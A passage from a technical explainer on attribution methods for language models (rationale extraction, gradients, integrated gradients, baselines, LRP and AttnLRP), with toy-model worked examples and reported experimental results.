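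All the text results came from a single random seed, which determines a model's starting values. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports averages over five seeds, and its gains were much smaller, from 66.5 to 67.1 for appearance and from 65.8 to 67.6 for smell. The basic model's smell scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 across seeds, so a comparison based on one seed could easily mislead. With the attacker, the standard deviation fell to 2.5, which may matter more than the higher average.

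### Replacing the prediction loss

*Breaking Free from MMI* goes further and stops training the selector on prediction loss. As described earlier, its selector looks for words that give the predictor's hidden vector a large norm. To find them, the selector minimizes

−log ‖h(Z)‖,

where h(Z) is the predictor's hidden vector for the rationale Z. The predictor still trains on the labels as usual.

To compare the two objectives, Liu, Deng and colleagues took human rationales for smell ratings and replaced some of the words with random ones from the same review. Once more than 60% of the words were genuine, adding more genuine words reduced the prediction loss only slowly, while the norm grew faster and faster. When few words were genuine, the norm was less useful than the prediction loss. Combining the two objectives worked best. For appearance, the combination had an F1 score of 75.2, compared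 with 72.7 for the norm alone and 66.5 for prediction loss alone.

But the new objective may not prevent degeneration, because the predictor still learns only from selected words. If the predictor has learned to respond to periods, a period may also produce a large norm.

### The selector may have already decided

Even a sensible-looking rationale may come from a selector that has already made the decision. Zheng and colleagues show how to build such a model:

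1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. If it answers "positive", select the three most positive words in the text. If it answers "negative", select the three most negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from those three words.
4. Train a single network to imitate steps 1 and 2, and use it as the selector.

The finished model has the standard design and its rationales contain relevant words, but a classifier hidden inside the selector makes the decision, and the rationale doesn't show how. Zheng and colleagues argue that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is little different from accepting a prediction without an explanation.

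Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an example of the possible harm. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to treat "Iran" as a negative sign, but training on human rationales has taught it to avoid showing such words. The selector then selects the label "negative" because of "Iran" but shows "disappointed" as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, although neither word would appear as evidence.

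Both examples are hypothetical, and the evidence that trained models behave this way is indirect. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for the model of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. The masks therefore contained some information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used it. Masks could also differ between classes because of the reviews themselves, for example if people need more words to complain than to praise.

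Zheng and colleagues tested whether selectors behave predictably. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with synonyms and looked at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 34% of these cases for HardKuma and 23% for the REINFORCE model. With HardKuma, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. After studying ten examples, graduate students tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, which is close to chance. These results show that the selectors are hard to understand, but a selector can be unpredictable without determining the prediction in advance.

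Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first answers from the full text, and the selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer. The selector can no longer influence the answer, and accuracy doesn't drop. However, the unselected words can now affect the answer directly. The selected words are enough to reproduce the answer, but the predictor may not have relied on them in the full text. The input-reduction experiments showed that this can happen, since a model gave the same answer when its input was reduced to the word "did".

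### What the exclusion guarantee covers

Defenders of rationale extraction reply that the original design still offers a guarantee that attention weights don't. Yu, Zhang and colleagues write that unselected input is "guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". They acknowledge the criticism that selectors are opaque and suggest that A2R's use of attention makes the selector easier to interpret, but they don't test this.

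As long as the mask completely removes the unselected words, the predictor's answer depends only on the selected words and their positions. This guarantee follows from the design, so it holds even for a degenerate rationale.

An unselected word can still affect the selection. In the first-and-last-word code, the rationale for "The film was not bad" is "bad". Deleting "not" makes the selector pick "The" instead, and the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". The guarantee held both times because the predictor never received "not", yet "not" determined the answer. The guarantee therefore applies to the predictor, given a particular selection, and not to the whole model.

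Someone disputing a decision can use the rationale to ask whether the selected words justify the answer, but can't use it to rule out that an unselected word, such as a nationality, influenced the result. To test that, they would have to change the word and rerun both the selector and the predictor. This is input perturbation, so they would again face the problem of choosing a replacement that keeps the text natural.

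## How do gradients assign importance to words?

Gradient methods measure how the model's score would change if a word's embedding changed very slightly, without altering the text itself. They differentiate the score with respect to the input embeddings and keep the model's parameters fixed, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the parameters. A single backward pass gives the derivative for every number in every embedding, because it starts at the output and reuses intermediate results as it works back to the input.

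### From hundreds of derivatives to one score

In the standard version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so each word in "The film was not bad" has 768 derivatives, which form a vector called the word's gradient. To highlight the text, the program has to turn each vector into one number.

One option is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Madsen and colleagues list two alternatives, the sum of the entries' absolute values and the largest absolute value. The length is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the embedding moves. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

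The other option, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and three words all have the gradient (3, −4).

| Word's embedding | Length of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) | 5 | 1 |
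| (−0.2, 0.1) | 5 | −1 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 5 | 0 |

The score is equally sensitive to all three embeddings, but gradient times input marks the first word as supporting the score, the second as opposing it and the third as irrelevant.

The dot product is an estimate of what would happen if the word's embedding became all zeros. Let e be the embedding and ∇F the gradient of the score at e. For a small change d,

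F(e + d) ≈ F(e) + ∇F · d.

Replacing the embedding with zeros is the change d = −e, so F(0) ≈ F(e) − ∇F · e. Rearranging gives

F(e) − F(0) ≈ ∇F · e.

The left side is the word's leave-one-out score, with a zero vector replacing the word. Gradient times input therefore estimates the leave-one-out scores of all words at once, without running the model on any shortened text.

The estimate is exact for a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere. For other models, the gradient describes behavior only near the input, so the estimate can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a whole embedding. Madsen and colleagues also report the objection that the input's values are not part of the model, so multiplying by them can make an explanation less faithful. A possible reply, based on the derivation, is that the multiplication turns a rate of change into the estimated effect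 of a removal.

The toy model has one number per word, n for "not" and b for "bad", and both are 1 in the full sentence. Differentiating F = −n − 2b + 4nb gives −1 + 4b = 3 for "not" and −2 + 4n = 2 for "bad". Multiplying by inputs of 1 leaves these unchanged, so gradient times input gives 3 and 2, the same as the leave-one-out scores. They match exactly because F is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

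### Saturation

The gradient can be zero for an input that accounts for the whole output, as in the earlier example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its formula is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. At x = 2, gradient times input is 0, although setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. The estimate therefore fails even as an approximation of leave-one-out. Researchers call this saturation.

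Redundant words have a similar effect. With e for "excellent" and s for "superb", the second toy model is e + s − es. The derivative for "excellent" is 1 − s, which is 0 when "superb" is present, and the derivative for "superb" is 1 − e, which is 0 when "excellent" is present. When both words are present, both get a score of 0, as they did with leave-one-out.

Probabilities saturate too. In a two-class classifier, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This factor multiplies the gradients of all the words in a sentence, so it doesn't change their ranking but makes scores from different sentences hard to compare. Differentiating the logit instead avoids the problem.

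### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with saturation. The method moves from a baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and adds up the effects along the way. If the program divides the line into m equal steps, each step changes feature i by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m. Multiplying this change by the derivative at that point estimates its effect. The sum over all steps is

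(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where k runs from 1 to m. As the steps become smaller, the sum approaches the exact definition:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

This is the total change in the feature multiplied by its average derivative along the line. For text, each feature is one dimension of one word's embedding, and a word's score is the sum of its dimensions' scores.

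In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the entire output. In the second toy model, "excellent" and "superb" each get ½.

For "The film was not bad", n and b increase together along the line from zero, so both equal α. The derivative for "not" is −1 + 4α, which rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1. The derivative for "bad" is −2 + 4α, which rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore assigns 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad", the same as their Shapley values.

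Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for the method from properties that they thought any attribution method should have, because they found that experiments could not separate a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from unnatural test inputs. Three of these properties do most of the work:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The saturation example shows that plain gradients lack this property.
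- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same scores. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and such a difference shouldn't affect the explanation. Any method that uses only true gradients has this property, but some methods with modified backward rules do not.
- Completeness: the scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′).

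Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) be the model's output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Its derivative is

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ,

with one term for each feature. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the integrated gradients. Sensitivity then follows, because if only one feature differs, it must receive the whole difference.

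The proof works for any smooth path between the two points, so paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. A path that adds "not" and then "bad" gives "not" a score of −1 and "bad" a score of 2. Reversing the order gives "not" 3 and "bad" −2. The scores add up to 1 in both cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Averages over several paths can also do this, and Shapley values are one such average.

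In practice, the program uses the sum rather than the integral. The toy model shows how the number of steps affects it.

| Steps | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| exact | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With one step and a zero baseline, the method is gradient times input. By completeness, the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), so if their total is far from that difference, the approximation should use more steps. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear.

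They also used the method to look for accidental patterns. In a model that predicted what kind of answer a question called for, "how many" supported a numeric answer, as it should. But the name "charles" supported a yes-or-no answer, which suggests the model had learned a quirk of its training data.

### Why real networks break the match

The toy model makes gradient methods look better than they are because its formula is the multilinear extension of the table. This means that if each word is present independently, with probabilities n and b, the formula gives the average score. For example, at n = b = ½ it gives −½, the average of the table's four scores (0, −1, −2 and +1). According to a theorem by Guillermo Owen, the derivative of this extension at α is a word's average contribution when every other word is present with probability α, and averaging that over all values of α gives the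 word's Shapley value. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this theorem to calculate Shapley values.

A neural network doesn't have to behave this way between 0 and 1. Suppose the toy model's last term were 4nb² instead of 4nb. The new model would give every real sentence the same score as the old one, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but the gradient methods would give different results for the two models.

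| Method | Toy model ("not", "bad") | Variant with 4nb² ("not", "bad") |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 2 | 3, 6 |
| Shapley values | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅔ |

Both gradient methods now rank "bad" above "not", although the two models give the same output for every text. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to networks whose outputs also match on inputs such as half a "bad". A language model trains on whole tokens, so its training doesn't directly determine what it does with half a token.

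Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the rule behind integrated gradients, a cost-sharing rule from economics, always matches the Shapley approach exactly when the function is the sum of two parts. One part may multiply different variables together but never a variable by itself, and the other is a sum of separate functions of single variables. The result assumes that both methods use the same baseline value for an absent feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version of the Shapley approach Baseline Shapley.

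Outside this class, the two answers can differ without either being wrong. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller value and determines the output, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each variable half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan considered the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

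How much Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients differ in practice depends on the network. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, trained ReLU networks on simulated data with five or eight variables and judged the differences to be modest. The two methods agree exactly when a function is a sum of separate effects, but they differed slightly on networks trained to approximate such a function. A language model has thousands of input dimensions and many more layers, so these results are weak evidence of how much the methods would differ on one.

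### The choice of baseline

An all-black image is a natural way to represent the absence of content, and it is also a valid input. Text has no obvious equivalent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends all-zero embeddings, even though no token has such an embedding. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents no importance. For the translation system, the baseline kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set every other embedding to zero.

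The baseline should also produce a score near zero, so that the importance scores divide up the output itself rather than its difference from another prediction. A near-zero score isn't enough, because a baseline can score zero and still contain information that affects the result.

The toy model's attributions depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With an empty text as the baseline, "not" gets 1 and "bad" gets 0. If the baseline is "The film was not ___", only b changes along the path, so "bad" gets 2, the whole difference between +1 and −1, and "not" gets 0. The first result explains why the review scores higher than no text, while the second explains why it scores higher than the same sentence without "bad". Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁x₂ and conclude that each result is valid for its own baseline.

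Many programs use the padding token's embedding as the baseline. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that the model never learns a meaning for this token, so its embedding could lie close to a real word's. That word would get a low score even if the model relied on it heavily, because the formula multiplies by its distance from the baseline. Enguehard prefers the mask token for models that have one, although later training on text without masks may weaken what they learned about it.

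Enguehard compared the two baselines on sentences from film reviews, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The measure was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. With the same models and formula, using the mask token as the baseline raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT, from 0.227 to 0.405 for RoBERTa and from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT.

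### Keeping the path close to real words

A better baseline doesn't solve the problem that points between two embeddings are not words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points may not reflect how the model normally behaves. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. For each word, it works in four steps:

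1. Find the word's nearest neighbors in the embedding space.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its dimensions lies between the current word's value and the baseline's.
4. Use the adjusted point as the next point on the path, then repeat the process from the anchor.

Suppose the word's embedding is (0.8, 0.4), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.6, 0.5) and the path has ten steps. The anchor's first dimension is in range, between 0 and 0.8, so it stays at 0.6. The second is above the limit of 0.4, so the program replaces it with the word's value moved a tenth of the way to the baseline, which is 0.36. The next point on the path is (0.6, 0.36). One version of the method picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.

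Sanyal and Ren report that, with a padding baseline, their method beat integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on short film-review sentences, it reduced the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word by about a third, from 0.344 to roughly 0.228, so the points were still not real words.

The evidence that closeness to words caused the improvement is weaker. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the method kept about nine tenths of its advantage over integrated gradients for DistilBERT on long film reviews, and about two thirds on another set of review sentences. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between closeness to words and their main measure of quality averaged only 0.32. For RoBERTa on long film reviews it was −0.68, so paths closer to words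 tended to have worse explanations.

The curved path also makes the approximation harder to control. Going from 10 to 300 points reduced the average error in completeness from 8.1% to 0.7% for integrated gradients but raised it from 2.3% to 11.0% for the discretized version. The error rose because each added point in the discretized version lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely. Inserting midpoints between the existing points corrects this, and three rounds lowered the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

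Enguehard's experiments cast further doubt on the explanation. The discretized method beat integrated gradients with a padding baseline, as Sanyal and Ren had found, but did worse than integrated gradients in most comparisons with a mask baseline. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) nevertheless tried a different non-linear path in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and reported better results than existing methods on almost every measure for sentiment and question answering.

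### Moving one word at a time

Both methods change the whole sentence at once, so the words at a given point on the path might not make sense together, even if each were a real word. Enguehard's alternative, sequential integrated gradients, moves a single word from the mask token's embedding to its own while keeping all the other words fixed. It repeats this separately for each word, then scales the scores by a common factor.

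| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

These comprehensiveness results are for the same film-review sentences as before. The sequential method had the highest score in every column, and the choice of baseline hardly affected its scores. It did not always score highest elsewhere. For RoBERTa on long film reviews with a mask baseline, integrated gradients scored 0.441 and the sequential method 0.404.

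Enguehard concludes that it is important to keep the meaning of the intermediate sentences close to the original. But the mathematics points to a simpler explanation. Completeness applies to each word's path separately, so the scores for all the dimensions of word i add up to

F(full text) − F(text with word i masked).

This sum is the word's score before scaling, and it equals the leave-one-out score when a mask token replaces the word. The points along the path affect how the score is divided among the word's dimensions, but not the total. In the toy model, the method would give 3 and 2 before scaling, as leave-one-out does, and 0 each to "excellent" and "superb".

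The method's success may therefore show that leave-one-out does well on this measure, which also removes words. The gradients are also unnecessary if the user wants only one score per word, because masking each word in turn gives the exact values. A sentence in these experiments had about 25 words, so 50 steps per word required around 1,250 gradient calculations, while masking would take 26 forward passes.

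### Cost and access

Gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients needs one of each for every step. For a text of 100 tokens, 50 steps take 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while leave-one-out takes 101 forward passes. Many of these steps can run in parallel because the points on a straight line are known in advance. The discretized method must find its points one after another, but can then calculate the gradients together. The sequential method multiplies the number of passes by the number of words. On a single graphics processor, Enguehard needed about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 long film reviews.

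Some networks don't need the extra steps. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, showed that removing the bias terms, the constants added at each layer, gives many networks the property F(αx) = αF(x) for any positive α. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients and satisfies completeness. Transformers would need further changes, because doubling the input to an attention block doesn't simply double its output.

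More computation doesn't guarantee more useful scores. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) extracted importance scores from translation models and fed them into the attention mechanism of a smaller student model. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all improved the student's translations less, and less consistently, than attention weights did. A variant that multiplies gradients by hidden states at an inner layer was among the best methods. The test may favor scores that resemble attention, because the student received them through its attention mechanism, and it measures usefulness to another model rather than faithfulness.

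All of these methods require the model's weights, or at least software that can run a backward pass through them. Anyone can therefore apply them to a model with downloadable weights, but not to one available only through a commercial interface.

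## How is a prediction traced back through a model's hidden states?

Unlike gradient methods, decomposition methods divide the output score, first among the model's hidden states and then among the input words. This is difficult because each hidden state mixes information from several words.

A left-to-right language model computes the next token's logits from the hidden state at the last position alone. After "The film was not bad", the whole score therefore comes from the position of "bad", even if attention brought much of the information there from "not". Dividing the score among positions at an inner layer shows which positions held the information at that layer, but it may have come from other positions.

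### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates one hidden state, h, as it reads each word. After the last word, T, it multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights, W, to get the logit for a class. The simplest decomposition of this logit gives word t the score W(hₜ − hₜ₋₁), which is how much the logit would change at that step if it were computed after every word.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, object that this assumes the network never forgets. LSTMs and GRUs, the two most common recurrent designs, have gates that determine how much of the old state to keep. If αₜ is the share kept at step t, the score becomes

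W(hₜ − αₜhₜ₋₁) · αₜ₊₁ · … · α_T,

with the multiplications by α applied separately to each dimension. The bracket is the word's own update, and the later factors show how much of that update survives to the end. The formula is exact for GRUs and approximate for LSTMs.

Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number, equal to the toy model's score for the words read so far. It is 0 after "was", −1 after "not" and +1 after "bad". The simplest decomposition gives "not" −1 and "bad" 2. If the gate keeps half of the old state at the last step, "not" gets −0.5 and "bad" gets 1.5. "Bad" scores positive both times because the network calculates the update for "bad" from a hidden state that already reflects "not", so the method credits the interaction between the two words to the later one.

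Du and colleagues tested the method on 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. For an LSTM, the drop was 0.318, compared with 0.207 for the simplest decomposition and 0.253 for integrated gradients. For a GRU, the advantage over gradient times input was small (0.311 versus 0.301). They also used the method to investigate why an LSTM classified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence. "Terribly" contributed most, which suggests that the network treated it like "terrible".

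The method can also score phrases, but a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, can give a phrase a score that differs from that sum. The user chooses a word or phrase, and the program splits every hidden state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves any other word. When the network multiplies two quantities, only the product of their phrase-only parts counts as phrase-only. For activation functions, the program averages each part's effect over the orders in which the parts could be added, much as in the calculation of Shapley values.

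Applied to the toy formula, this idea gives "not" a score of −1, "bad" −2 and "not bad" +1. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the sum of its words' scores, or 1 − (−3) = 4.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began in 2015 as a way to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) gives its general principle, the conservation rule, which keeps the total relevance the same in every layer from the output back to the input.

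In a linear layer, neuron j adds up contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ from its inputs to get a value zⱼ. The most common LRP rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to those contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Each input's share of a neuron's relevance is its contribution divided by the sum of all contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 4, they receive 6 and −2. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares become very large. Contributions of 5 and −4.9, for example, split the same relevance of 4 into 200 and −196. Programs therefore add a small number, ε, to the magnitude of the sum, which absorbs a little relevance. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance back unchanged.

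The toy model needs a slightly different form to show these rules at work, because its formula multiplies two inputs. The formula

F = −n − 2b + 4 · ReLU(n + b − 1)

gives the same score for every combination of words. For the full sentence, LRP proceeds as follows:

1. The output has a relevance of 1. It splits into −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +4 for the ReLU.
2. The ReLU passes its 4 back to its input, n + b − 1.
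3. The contributions to that input are 1, 1 and −1, so "not" gets 4, "bad" gets 4 and the constant gets −4.
4. In total, "not" has 3, "bad" has 2 and the constant has −4, which add up to 1.

Relevance is conserved only if the constant counts as an input. The scores for the words match gradient times input, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are equivalent on ReLU networks without constants. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes another option: dividing the constant's share equally among the other inputs, which gives "not" a score of 1 and "bad" a score of 0.

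DeepLIFT, a related method from 2017, passes back the change from a reference input. With an empty text as the reference, the full sentence raises the ReLU's input by 2, from −1 to 1, and its output by 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore multiplies each change in the input by ½. Each word raised the input by 1, so each gets ½ × 4 = 2 from the ReLU. The totals are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and the constant gets nothing because it didn't change.

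This also solves the saturation problem. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, LRP assigns the whole output to the constant, while DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns it to x. Sarpong and Commey add that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the changes in the input are small enough.

Ding, Liu and colleagues applied LRP to a machine translation system in 2017, tracing its hidden states back to both the source words and the words it had already produced. They used the results to study errors such as omitted words. Achtibat and colleagues describe this work as the first use of LRP on attention layers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* later applied LRP to a transformer but stopped at an inner layer, because it was meant to compare attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block), not words.

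### Why transformers break conservation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treated gradient times input as a form of LRP, checked whether each part of a transformer conserved relevance, and found two parts that did not.

The first was attention. An attention head produces a weighted sum of vectors, Σ pᵢxᵢ, and also calculates the weights pᵢ from vectors in the text. A word can therefore affect the result through both its own vector and the weights, and gradient times input counts both effects in full. The toy model's product term, 4nb, shows the problem if n stands for an attention weight and b for the vector it multiplies. The term equals 4, but gradient times input assigns 4 to each factor, for a total of 8.

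The second was layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to nearly zero. The share of relevance that survives is

ε / (variance + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

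Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants while computing the explanation. Attention and layer normalization then become linear, so the ordinary LRP rule applies. A programmer only has to block gradients through those quantities and compute gradient times input. The model's prediction doesn't change, and the explanation takes no longer to compute than before.

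With these changes, the scores added up to nearly the model's output, and the researchers attribute the small gaps to constants in the linear layers. They also started with a text made entirely of unknown-word tokens and restored the real words, most relevant first, while recording the probability of the correct class. On short film reviews, the area under the resulting probability curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with only the standard deviation in layer normalization held constant, and 0.908 with both. Almost all the improvement therefore came from the layer normalization change. For emotions in tweets, the areas were 0.652, 0.675, 0.735 and 0.750, so holding the attention weights constant helped a little more there.

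### Fixed attention weights or equal shares

If a method treats the attention weights as constants, a word gets no credit for directing the model's attention to another word. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, also passes relevance through the weights. When the model multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP assigns half of the product's relevance to each. The table applies the options to the toy model's product term.

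| How 4nb is divided | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" is a fixed weight | −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 1 |
| "bad" is a fixed weight | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 0 = −2 | 1 |
| equal shares (AttnLRP) | −1 + 2 = 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 1 |
| gradient times input | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 5 |

The first three rows all satisfy completeness, so we can't use completeness to tell which is right. Equal shares give the Shapley values, and Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal-shares rule as the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. Treating "not" as a fixed weight makes "bad" look strongly positive, because "bad" gets credit for a reversal that "not" helped cause.

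The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into proportions. If N raw scores are all zero, softmax still gives each position a weight of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its input. AttnLRP lets an implied constant absorb that part. Its rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ is the resulting weight and R′ᵢ is that weight's relevance. Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 0, which gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. The first raw score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second gets 0, and the constant absorbs 0.76. For layer normalization, AttnLRP uses a rule equivalent to treating the standard deviation as a constant.

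Achtibat and colleagues tested both approaches by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. For film reviews classified by LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50, fixed attention weights 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top token was part of the annotated answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for fixed attention weights. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Mixtral's gap may be larger because it has extra softmax functions and multiplications outside its attention blocks.

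However, equal sharing lacks implementation invariance, meaning that its scores depend on how the program calculates the same result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program calculates (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets half the relevance and the other two numbers share the rest, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it calculates 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

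To measure the effect, You et al. built two small image classifiers with the same weights but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers correlated at only 0.79. The classifiers had no softmax. In a real transformer, softmax comes between the multiplications and prevents this kind of regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flaw matters there.

You et al. also compared both approaches with leave-one-out on BERT. On short film reviews, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 when attention weights were held fixed and 0.22 for AttnLRP, mostly because of the middle and later layers. They suspect the softmax rule caused the difference. When several raw scores are large and similar, the effect of a tiny change to one of them is a poor guide to the effect of removing that word altogether. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost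 equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

Agreement with leave-one-out is a questionable goal because leave-one-out counts interactions more than once. The toy model also gives the opposite result. Across its five words, AttnLRP's scores correlate at about 0.8 with leave-one-out, while the scores computed with "not" as a fixed weight have a correlation of 0.

Both approaches may also leave out word order. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and that this also breaks conservation.

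LRP also gives every neuron a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to examine how Phi-1.5 completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and found a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This tests directly whether the neurons affect the output, but it is a single example. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns which parts of a model to keep did better than AttnLRP at finding the components responsible for a behavior. That benchmark evaluates rankings of components such as attention heads, so it doesn't show which method scores words better.

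### Following each token forward

ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, tracks contributions from the input to the output. At each layer, it estimates what share of each position's new vector came from each position in the layer below, based on how close each lower position's contribution is to the combined vector. Multiplying the tables of shares from successive layers then gives each input token's share in the final hidden states.

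Suppose in each of two layers, the position of "bad" takes 40% of its information from the position of "not" and 60% from itself, while the position of "not" contains only "not". After the first layer, the position of "bad" is 40% "not". After the second, it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% "not". Someone who looked only at the second layer would conclude that "bad" was the main source, when most of the information came from "not".

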